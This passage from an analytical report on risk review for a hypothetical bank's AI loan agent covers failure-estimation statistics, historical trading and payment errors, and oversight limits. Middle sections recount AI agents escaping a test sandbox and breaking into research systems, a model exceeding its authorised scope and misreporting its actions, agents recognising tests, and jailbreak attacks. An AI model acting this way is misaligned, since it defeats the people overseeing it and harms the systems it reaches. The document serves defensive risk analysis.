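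A braking system also has little in common with the loan agent in the areas where STPA is most useful. It has three controllers and one human operator, the driver. Similar results on a car do not mean that an FMEA would have found the missing reason on the bank's referral form. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA for systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts, but it compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

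The hospital and car studies suggest that the choice of people may matter at least as much as the choice of method. Different people using the same method produced different lists, while groups that shared members produced similar lists using different methods. Two studies are not enough to settle this, but a bank that has finished one analysis and can do another should give the second to new people, even if it also changes the method.

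### Estimating how many failures remain

Two separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many failures both teams missed. Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers use the same calculation in inspections, where several people separately read the same code and list its defects.

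Suppose two teams at the invented bank work separately. Team A lists 24 failure modes, Team B lists 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found 12 of Team A's 24, or half. If Team B is equally good at finding the failures that Team A missed, then its 20 are half of all the failures there are:

estimated total = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together the teams have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 failures, so about 8 remain.

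The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range that extends to about 48 failures, which would leave 16 to find. The estimate also depends on someone's judgement of which entries match. For example, "Income too high" and "the agent uses December's pay" might describe one failure or two.

| Entries counted as shared | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated to remain |
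|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 12 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 | 48 | 34 | 14 |

The teams should agree on how to match entries before they compare lists, because a team that wants to finish can easily find a few more matches.

The more serious problem is that the two teams are likely to miss the same things. Suppose the agent really has 60 failure modes, and 20 of them depend on knowledge that nobody at the bank has, such as how a model behaves when its supplier changes it. Both teams can only find failures among the other 40, and they produce the same lists as before. The formula still gives 40, so the bank believes that 8 failures remain when the true number is 28, and it can't detect the mistake from the lists.

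The estimate is also too low when some failures are merely harder to think of than others. Suppose 20 of the 60 are obvious, so each team has a 90% chance of finding each one, and 40 are obscure, with a 10% chance. On average, each team lists 22 failures, and about 17 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 29. Together the teams have found about 27, so the list seems to be missing only 2 failures when it is missing about 33. The lists overlap so much because both teams found most of the obvious failures.

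The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of engineers and the other of underwriters, they may look in different places, so their lists overlap less. For Shebl's hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which 64 would remain unfound. That may be too high, because the teams had different specialists and she had trouble matching entries. But both teams overlooked omitted doses, so they had at least one blind spot in common.

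If the estimated number of missed failures is large, the bank has good reason to hold another session, but a small estimate doesn't give it much reason to stop. The bank can make the estimate more useful by keeping the teams apart and not giving both the same catalogue of failures beforehand. If it cannot staff two full teams, it could split six people into two groups of three for the first day, compare their lists, and then have them work together.

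### Language models as analysts

A language model can produce a failure list in minutes, which makes it an attractive choice for a second team. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard analysis for cars, using 3,000 cases from engineers' workshops in industry. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody requested, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary.

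Each model received three solved examples and then a new situation. It had to describe the hazardous event and say who was at risk. It also had to rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily the driver could avoid it. A fixed table turns these three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the car's safety requirements must be.

With the examples alone, all nine models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation. They often left out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally do well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 0.20. A language model graded the answers, but its scores closely tracked those of certified engineers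 on a sample of 180 answers.

Some of the low scores may be unfair. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the printed situation doesn't mention a hill.

The models were no better at assigning risk classes. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 and chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. A short set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made the results worse. The share of cases they wrongly placed in the lowest class, where ordinary quality management is enough, rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

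This is a reason for the bank not to let a model fill in the severity column. A lending worksheet has no equivalent of the car industry's detailed rating standard, so there is little reason to expect a model to rate severity better for lending. SAFARI does not test whether a model can complete a failure list, because every case starts with a description of what has gone wrong.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, then has a language model fill in each one. Models from five suppliers analysed an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. They produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so the length of a bank's list could depend heavily on which model it uses.

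The researchers also had four models analyse the tool itself, then searched the results for keywords linked to 21 principles of good analysis and 8 principles of good governance.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Analysis principles found (of 21) | Governance principles found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 17 | 8 |

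Longer lists covered more governance principles, but with diminishing returns. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nearly twice as many entries as Gemini and covered two more principles. All four models together covered no more than Claude Sonnet 4 alone. Some of the apparent coverage also came from length alone. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 66 words to 490 without adding any components, a pair of models wrote a third more entries, and the number of principles covered rose from 4 to 8.

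These figures are only a rough guide to coverage. A keyword search can match a sentence that identifies no real problem, and a check by a second language model showed only moderate agreement with the search results. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison. The four models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

So far, language models have clearly made failure lists longer. They have probably also improved coverage somewhat, mainly by working through combinations that people find tedious, but neither study measures how many real failures they find that a competent team would miss. The bank can measure this itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model proposes 183 entries, the team spends two minutes on each, and it keeps nine that were not already on its list. The bank has then spent about six hours of one person's time to find nine more failures, which is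 worthwhile if one of them is serious.

The team should read the model's list only after its own discussion, as with the published catalogues. The bank should not use two runs of the same model as the two teams in a capture-recapture estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same results in three runs, with 128 unsafe control actions each time. If the entries match, the formula gives a total of 128, which would mean that nothing is missing.

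### Signs of a thin list

A validator cannot see what is missing from a finished list, but she can look for signs that the team stopped too early. These checks are rules of thumb, and a list can pass all of them and still omit something important.

She might start by searching the list for the word "underwriter". The loan agent refers three kinds of case to underwriters, so the list should include ways they can fail, such as approving a loan without opening the documents. An incomplete list mentions underwriters only in the column for controls. This check is especially important for a list drafted by a language model. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* prompts its model to state which types of hazard it may have missed, and gives organisational and human factors as examples.

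A list may also leave out combined failures. To check, the validator can pick two rows that affect the same decision, such as an income that is slightly too high and a debt missing from the credit report, and ask the team what the agent does when both occur. If the team has to work out the answer on the spot, it has probably considered each row only in isolation.

A list where every control has a good rating is suspicious for a different reason. Rating a control "weak" creates work, so teams have a motive to avoid it. If "underwriter reviews the case" appears in 20 rows with the same favourable detection score, the validator should ask how many errors underwriters caught the last time anyone checked. A believable list includes some weak controls and some whose effectiveness nobody knows yet.

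Wording copied from a catalogue is easy to spot because it could describe any system at any bank, as in "The model may produce inaccurate output, leading to unfair outcomes." The validator can replace "loan agent" with "customer service chatbot" in each row and see whether it still makes sense. If most rows do, the team has probably not asked how each failure would happen with these tools, these four rules and this referral queue. A few general rows are legitimate, because some failures, such as those caused by a supplier changing the model, can affect a chatbot too.

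She should also check what the team has ruled out. In one test of the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, eight of a model's answers broke off partway, and the software recorded those entries as "not applicable". Anyone reading only the finished table could have concluded that the model had considered and dismissed eight dangers, so the team should give a reason next to every "not applicable".

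The validator can spend an hour with the rules and the tool descriptions and write down ten failures of her own before opening the team's list. If six of them are also on the team's list, that list may contain roughly 60% of the failures that someone like her would think of. With only ten failures, the true figure could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The team can also add the four failures it missed.

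## Failures that design review misses

People list possible failures by studying a description of a system, so even a thorough list can miss failures that don't show up in any description. Three documented cases at financial firms, none involving an AI agent, help separate the failures a competent review could have listed from those that only a test or a limit on the live system would have stopped.

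### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC, the US markets regulator, traced the failure to 2003 in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). That year, Knight stopped using a router function but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted the shares already traded and determined when the function should stop, but did not retest the function.

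In July 2012 Knight installed new software to replace the old function, and reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician copied the new software to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. On 1 August the switch therefore started the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

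Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not set these up as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, Knight made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

A review team applying the HAZOP guide word "less" to the installation step would probably have asked what happens if the software reaches only some of the servers. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. A review was much less likely to reveal that the old function could no longer stop, because Knight had retired the function years before and finding the fault required running it.

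A limit on the live router would have helped whatever the cause. Knight had no software that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but the screen that staff watched did not display the limit. Nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011, staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how the router might malfunction. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

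### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders, 2020

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on a $7.8 million interest payment from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders. Instead, it sent them the entire loan balance, nearly $1 billion, from its own money. Three people had approved the payment. The trial court found that staff had to fill in three fields in the loan software to keep the principal inside the bank. They filled in only one, which all three approvers believed was enough.

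The second and third approvals added almost no protection because all three people shared the same mistaken idea of what the fields did. The approvals would still look very safe on a worksheet that treated them as independent, because if each person caught 90% of wrong payments, only one in 1,000 would get past all three.

A review team could easily have listed "pays the principal as well as the interest" as a possible failure and asked for software that rejects any payment far larger than the interest due. The team could not have learned from the written procedure whether staff understood the three fields, but a few practice payments might have shown that they did not.

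The mistake was also hard to undo. According to the law firm Herrick, Citibank began asking for the money back the next day, and some lenders returned it. More than two years later, on 8 September 2022, an appeal court ruled that the others must return about $500 million.

### Citigroup's trading error, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares, meaning many stocks in one instruction. The trader typed the value into the field for the number of units and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system issued 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override, then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

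| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system rejected it | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it while the orders were running | $163 billion |
| It was still active when the trader cancelled | About $25 billion |
| The trading system sold it | $1.4 billion |

The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, but the warnings, which a person could override, stopped none of it. The 0.3% that got through was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

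The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders after about 15 minutes. The monitoring staff did not raise the alarm in time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that one monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A second team, covering for absent colleagues, failed to react to 284 other alerts.

A review could have found the most important gap by comparing Citigroup's New York and London desks. New York had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and London had none. In 2018 internal auditors tested 19 controls in this trading business, judged four of them badly designed and rated overall effectiveness at 79%. If that score was the share of controls not judged badly designed (15 out of 19), it measured only the controls that existed, so a missing limit could not lower it.

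Documents would have been less help in predicting how a huge order would move between systems. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems individually without testing how trades flowed across them.

### What carries over to an agent

The hypothetical bank could repeat most of these mistakes. If its agent runs on several servers, one might keep an old prompt after a rule change. Its logs could fill with warnings that nobody reads, and a second approver could rely on the same favourable summary as the first.

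The loan agent would cause losses more slowly than Knight's software did. It receives about 100 applications per working day, so it would decide about nine in the 45 minutes that Knight's loss took. But a lending error can continue for months, because borrowers take that long to default. It may also be harder to diagnose. Knight's engineers could eventually find the faulty code, whereas an agent can misread a payslip even when all its code is correct.

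Courts and regulators documented these cases because the losses were large, so the cases can't tell us how often reviews and approvals prevent a loss. But they do show that someone can read a procedure and still not know what people and software will do. US banking agencies accept in SR 26-2 that material risk can remain after validation. With an agent, much of that risk comes from the model's own behaviour.

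### Behaviour that the design does not determine

The loan agent's documents describe what the bank asked the language model to do. The model's behavior also depends on its training, which the bank never saw.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release and was running with fewer safeguards than its public products. No one had directed the agents to do this. A design review would have recorded "no internet access" as a control, but that control failed.

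OpenAI found that the incident happened partly because the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

This doesn't mean the loan agent is likely to attack another company, since it would use a public model, with more safeguards and far fewer tools. The finding about impossible tasks is more relevant, because some applications can't be decided under the rules. The agent needs an acceptable way to stop, which for now is referral. A target for fewer referrals would make the agent less likely to refer these applications.

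One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. As with Knight's emails, the warnings did not reach someone who understood them and could stop the system.

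In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The bank should therefore take its record of events from the tools and the lending system, not from the agent's summary.

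The decision also shows that tests can reveal behaviour that a design does not. But OpenAI was looking for this behaviour, and a supplier's tests don't cover a particular bank's rules and tools. In Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), Naresh Raheja, a former OCC official who now works on AI risk, says that agents can behave after launch in ways that neither testing nor validation revealed. Reuters also reports that no bank has so far had an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

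Design documents sometimes describe components that the actual system lacks. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, 7 of which had published code. In four of those seven, the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation described. In one case, the missing component was a risk management agent, so anyone who reviewed only the documents would have credited the system with a control it did not have, though research prototypes are probably less complete than a bank's systems.

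When design review misses a failure, banks can still rely on controls that work regardless of what the model does. The lending system can reject a forbidden approval, a separate log can record every attempt, and a person on duty can switch the agent off.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. OpenAI reports that the agents in the July incident frequently reasoned about how the test would be scored. Some had read published material about the test and concluded that the correct answer alone would not be enough. OpenAI's version required only the correct answer, so the agents carried on for days after they had what they needed.

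These agents knew they were in a test, and some knew which one. Trying to satisfy an imagined marking scheme led them to do more damage, so a model that recognises a test may look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in live use. The evidence comes from a cybersecurity exercise that was easy to identify as a test. OpenAI gives no figure for how often models recognise less obvious tests, so it is unclear whether the loan agent would recognise one.

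The effect on a failure rate could be large. Suppose the agent makes a certain error in 2% of live applications but in only 0.5% of those that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of the test cases (all invented figures). The test would then measure:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

The bank would expect 16 errors a month and get 40. Running more tests would not help, because the measured rate would converge on 0.8%.

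The bank can make tests harder for the model to recognise by using real documents from old applications and removing obvious clues, such as an applicant called "Test Customer". It can also compare the agent's error rate in tests with its rate in shadow mode. A large difference could mean that the model recognises the tests or that the test cases are too easy. After launch, underwriters can recheck a random sample of the agent's real decisions.

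### When the supplier changes the model

The invented bank rents its language model from a supplier. The supplier can retrain the model, adjust its safeguards or withdraw the version the bank tested without any change to the bank's own documents.

A newer model may be less safe than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which says the original report did not name the evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggests one reason. The model had become less likely to slack off when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. With a more persistent model, the loan agent might complete more applications, but it might also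 retry a failed identity check when it should refer the case.

OpenAI withheld this model, which is some reassurance about suppliers. But a supplier decides what is acceptable for all its customers, and models with known weaknesses reach the market. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

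The bank can ask for a contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice before any change. It should still run its own checks, for example by putting 60 saved applications through the agent every night. If a change makes the agent fail on 5% of such applications, and the failures are independent, the first night's run has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of showing at least one failure. If the change affects only 0.5% of applications, the chance falls to 26%. Repeating the same 60 applications might add little, so the bank should replace some of them regularly. It should also run its full set of tests before it accepts a new version.

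### When customers and data change

An agent can also get worse even if the bank changes nothing. Suppose it misjudges the income of 1% of applicants with one employer and 8% of those who get work through several apps. These figures and the shares in the table are invented.

| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with several sources of work | 5% | 25% |
| Overall error rate | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35% | 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% = 2.75% |
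| Errors in 2,000 applications | 27 | 55 |

The agent performs as well as before with each group, but its errors have doubled. A design review could have listed "struggles with irregular income", and a test could have measured the 8%, but neither could have predicted how many people with irregular incomes would apply the following year. More might have applied because a local factory closed or a website started recommending the bank to drivers.

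Controls can go out of date in the same way. When the COVID pandemic began and share prices became more volatile, Citigroup raised the threshold of a control that suspended live orders. The FCA found that Citigroup then failed to check whether the new level was still effective. Two years later, this was one of the controls that should have limited the London trader's mistake. A temporary exception needs an end date. For instance, if the bank accepts looser income matches while a payroll provider has problems, the looser setting should expire automatically unless someone renews it.

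To notice a change in its customers, the bank needs to record the features that affect the agent's errors, such as type of work, employer and payslip layout. When one group grows past an agreed share, the validator can recalculate the expected errors as in the table. New document types need new tests because the bank has no error rate for them.

### Attackers who adapt

Most failures on the bank's list happen by accident, but fraudsters adapt to the bank's controls. If the bank rejects one kind of forged payslip, a fraudster can try another, and because the agent decides quickly, he soon learns whether it worked.

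A low attack success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of fooling the agent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed, and the attacker can then repeat it.

Newer models seem harder to fool. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, but this is the company's own assessment. OpenAI also retests the model against jailbreaks it found earlier, which shows only that those jailbreaks no longer work. Wang and Saxena cite studies in which hidden instructions still succeeded against recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

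The bank should therefore assume that some attack will eventually work and limit how much an attacker can gain from it. The lending system can restrict how many applications it accepts from one device and how many loans it pays into one account. It can also look for approved applications that are suspiciously similar, such as six with payslips from different employers that all have the same misaligned column. The bank should keep paying testers to attack the agent after launch, because fraudsters will keep attacking it too.

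### Reviewers who stop checking

Worksheets often list human approval as a control, but they cannot show how carefully the person will check. Suppose an underwriter decides 20 referrals a day, and one in 500 involves a false identity (both figures are invented). She will see a false identity about once every 25 working days. In between, she will see hundreds of genuine applicants and learn to trust the agent's summary. Skipping the documents saves her time every day, and she rarely sees any harm from it.

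The Citigroup warnings had a similar weakness, because the trader could override 646 of the 711 warnings in the pop-up without scrolling through them. The Citigroup and Revlon cases show that having many warnings or approvers does not guarantee that anyone checks. The cases cannot show how often reviewers normally catch mistakes, because nobody investigates a payment that an approver correctly stopped.

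Reuters reports that banks need to record whether a person approved an agent's action, which helps them reconstruct an incident. But the record doesn't prove that the person reviewed the action before clicking the button.

The invented bank can measure its underwriters' checking directly by adding a few applications with known faults to the queue and counting how many they catch. It must remove these applications before any money goes out. It can also ask the underwriter to calculate the ratio from the documents before the software shows her the agent's summary, so that she has her own figure to compare with it. For the worst losses, such as a loan to an impostor, a hard limit should apply even after a person approves.

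### Many firms' agents reacting alike

Each bank reviews its own agent, but the harm an agent causes can depend on what other firms' agents do at the same time. Several banks may rent the same language model, give it similar instructions and use the same data.

The best evidence comes from trading. Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models traded a single holding. All three sold their entire holding after one fake headline. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. In another experiment, without fake news, the agents sold when prices fell, and their selling deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%.

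The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls outside the language model removed both effects: an automatic halt that did not wait for the model to respond, and hard limits on losses. The size of the crashes depends on the set-up, since each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time. Real traders would vary more in how much they sell and when. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents that look safe alone can cause harm together than it is of how far prices would fall.

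Using different models may not help as much as one would expect. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If each pair of *n* forecasters has the same correlation ρ between its errors, a standard formula gives:

equivalent number of independent forecasters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ten forecasters, a result of 1.4 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones.

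Loan decisions are slower than trades, and the bank's four rules leave its agent little room to react to news, so shared weaknesses are a more realistic danger. Suppose five lenders use the same model, and a fraudster finds a forged payslip that the model accepts. He could borrow $8,000 from each lender in one afternoon, $40,000 in total, before any lender's credit report showed the other loans. If the model misreads an honest applicant's unusual payslip, all five lenders might refuse her.

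When many lenders depend on the same model, a bank cannot find the resulting risk by reviewing or testing its own agent. It can limit its own losses, exchange fraud warnings with other lenders and ask its supplier about errors that other customers have reported. Only a regulator or an industry body could see how many lenders depend on the model.

### The case for design review

Defenders of design review can reasonably reply that nobody needs to predict what an agent will do with a power it does not have. A review can remove a power before the agent makes its first decision, while tests and monitoring can only respond to behaviour that has already occurred. Design review should work best when an agent has few possible actions and the bank can reverse them.

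Large US banks appear to agree. Reuters reports, citing unnamed sources, that several have responded to the July incident by restricting what their agents can access, which credentials they hold and how long they can run. Citigroup's error also supports the argument, because hard blocks designed in advance stopped more than half of the basket before it reached the trading system.

The loan agent suits this approach fairly well because it has only eight tools. The table shows what a review could achieve for the most important ones.

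| Tool | What a review can remove or limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read application | The agent's account cannot edit anything or open outside websites | Hidden text influences which tool the model uses next |
| Pull credit report | The tool rejects requests without an identity match, and allows one report per application | The report is out of date |
| Approve | The lending system rejects any loan outside the four rules and pays out the next morning | The loan fits the rules, but a figure behind it is wrong |
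| Decline | The lending system checks the ratio and writes the reasons | The verified income is wrong, and a qualified applicant gives up |
| Refer | The lending system fills in the figures and the reason | The underwriter does not check them |

Delaying the payment shows design review at its best. It costs almost nothing and gives the bank a few hours to cancel an approval that would otherwise be difficult to undo. A refusal is harder to reverse, because by the time the bank writes to the applicant again, she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

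However, the limits have to work in practice. OpenAI's test environment was also designed to cut the agents off from the outside world, and the agents got around it. Reviewers can require the loan agent's account to be read-only, but someone still has to confirm that it is by logging in and trying to change an application. Reviewers also can't impose a limit that nobody thought of, which is why the London desk lacked one that New York had used for nine years.

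The bank could go further and remove the approve and decline tools, so that the agent only made recommendations. Underwriters would then decide all 2,000 applications a month. At ten minutes each, that would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. The agent could no longer lend money itself, but the bank would depend completely on two people to catch its errors, and they would see mostly correct recommendations all day. If they stopped checking, the agent would in effect be deciding again, even though the bank had documented it as only making recommendations.

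For the loan agent, then, the reply holds for bad behaviour by the model but not for bad information. With the limits in the table, even an agent that ignored its instructions completely could approve only loans that fit the four rules. But the woman's loan fits them too, because her credit report omits a car loan and the calculator therefore returns 35% instead of the real 43%. A design review can list this failure, but no limit on the agent's authority would stop the loan. The bank could learn how often this happens by rechecking a sample of approved customers a month later, when the missing debts have had time to appear.

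## Deciding whether and how to launch

For each serious failure on its list, the invented bank has five options. It should consider them in this order:

1. Remove the authority, so the agent cannot take the action at all.
2. Set a hard limit, so software outside the agent rejects the action in dangerous conditions.
3. Require human approval before the action takes effect.
4. Detect the failure afterwards and reverse it.
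5. Accept the failure, with a named person who answers for it.

Safeguards are ranked by how much has to go right for them to work. Removing a tool from the agent works whatever the model does. A hard limit works if the code and its data are correct, while human approval also needs a reviewer with enough time and attention. Detection is usually weaker still because the damage may be done before anyone notices. But an automatic check that cancels a duplicate loan overnight is probably more reliable than approval by an underwriter with 30 cases to clear.

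The table applies the options to four of the loan agent's failures, with invented details.

| Failure | Choice | What the bank does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal notice gives a false reason | Remove the authority | The agent can no longer write notices; the lending system writes them from the verified figures | A verified figure is wrong |
| The agent lends to an impostor | Hard limit | The lending system rejects approvals until every identity source has confirmed the match | The impostor has stolen every detail |
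| The agent counts a bonus as monthly pay | Human approval | The income tool flags any month more than 15% above the applicant's average, and an underwriter decides | The underwriter misses the bonus |
| The credit report omits a recent debt | Detect and reverse, then accept | The credit bureau reports new debts overnight, and the lending system cancels the loan before paying out | The other lender has not reported the debt yet |

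The bank chooses human approval for these cases because some employers report salary and bonus as one figure, so the income tool can't always leave the bonus out. If payroll records always labelled bonuses, nobody would need to review these cases.

Suppose the agent approves 1,000 loans a month, averaging $7,000, and 1% of them exceed the 40% limit because of a debt nobody could see. The head of personal lending would be accepting ten such loans a month, worth $70,000. Her approval should be limited to that amount and expire on a set date. Accepting losses for the bank is easier to justify than accepting them for customers, since a customer whose real ratio is 43% never agreed to the risk. The bank should therefore also decide what to offer such customers, perhaps lower payments, when it finds the missing debt.

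### What US banks were changing in November 2026

The changes that Reuters reported on 23 November at large and mid-sized US banks mostly remove access or set hard limits. Reuters did not name any of the banks, and its sources for the changes were anonymous.

| Change | Unnamed sources | What the loan agent's bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access, with agents kept apart from critical systems | Four | Let the agent reach only the systems behind its eight tools |
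| Restricted credentials, and test environments isolated from daily operations | Two | Give the agent its own account, which cannot reach live cases during tests |
| Limits on running time | One | End any run that lasts longer than ten minutes and refer the case |
| Passwords and records out of the agent's reach | One | Keep the log where the agent cannot edit it |
| "Kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it started | Four | Stop new approvals and list the unfinished applications |
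| Backup processes for work such as lending | One | Decide who handles applications while the agent is off |

The same people may be counted in several rows, so the counts are only a rough guide to how well supported each change is. Three sources said some of the access controls already existed and that banks had tested, reinforced or extended them. The report shows what banks were worried about, but not whether the changes work.

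These changes concern banks' own agents, but customers also use outside agents to log in to their accounts. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), in October JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they blocked these outside agents, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer.

The backup process will probably be the hardest part for the invented bank. The agent handles about 100 applications a day, and at 20 minutes each, underwriters would need about 33 hours a day to replace it, more than four people's work. If the bank does not have those people, its shutdown plan should specify when the bank will stop taking new applications. Otherwise, staff may hesitate to switch off a faulty agent because of the queue that would follow.

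### How much an underwriter can review

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching oversight to risk, rates AI loan approval as high risk and gives a loan officer the final decision. The invented bank has too few underwriters to review every application, so it has to treat human approval as a control that can cover only a limited number of them.

Reviewing 15% of the 2,000 monthly applications takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each, and reviewing 30% takes 200 hours. The repaired rules could easily produce the higher share, because the agent now refers both large loans with an acceptable ratio and small loans with unverified income. In the figures invented earlier, these were 15% and 12% of applications.

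Suppose the bank has 120 underwriting hours a month. With 600 referrals a month, the underwriters decide 360 and leave 240 for the next. After about six weeks, new referrals wait more than 30 days, and the bank starts to miss its deadline under Regulation B. The underwriters could instead decide all 600 by spending 12 minutes on each case instead of 20.

Working faster can cancel out the benefit of reviewing more cases. In an invented example, the riskiest 300 applications include six bad loans, and the next 300 include 1.5 on average. An underwriter catches 85% of bad loans when spending 20 minutes on each case, but 60% when spending 12 minutes.

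| Cases reviewed | Bad loans missed in review | Bad loans that nobody reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, at 20 minutes each | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 600, at 12 minutes each | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The bank would have doubled its referrals and let more bad loans through. The FSB recommends risk-based triggers, which the bank should set according to the hours it has for review.

### Whether people catch wrong recommendations

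The clearest figures on catching errors in credit decisions come from an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed each participant five decisions made by a simple algorithm, three of which were wrong. Some participants saw only a list of the available data, while others saw which facts mattered and the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

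| Error behind the wrong refusal | Caught with the data list | Caught with the rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm used false data | 92% | 92% |
| It relied on one fact and ignored the rest | 77% | 59% |
| It ignored a relevant fact, such as a very high income | 51% | 31% |

The people who saw the rule caught fewer wrong decisions but were more confident that they could challenge one. Belton and colleagues suggest that they may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. An underwriter who reads "ratio 35%, rule 4, approve" could similarly confirm the arithmetic without asking whether the income includes a bonus.

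The participants were members of the public, so underwriters might do better. But the experimental task was easier than working through a real queue. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make mistakes, most of the decisions were wrong, and anyone could spot the false data by comparing it with the applicant's profile on the same screen.

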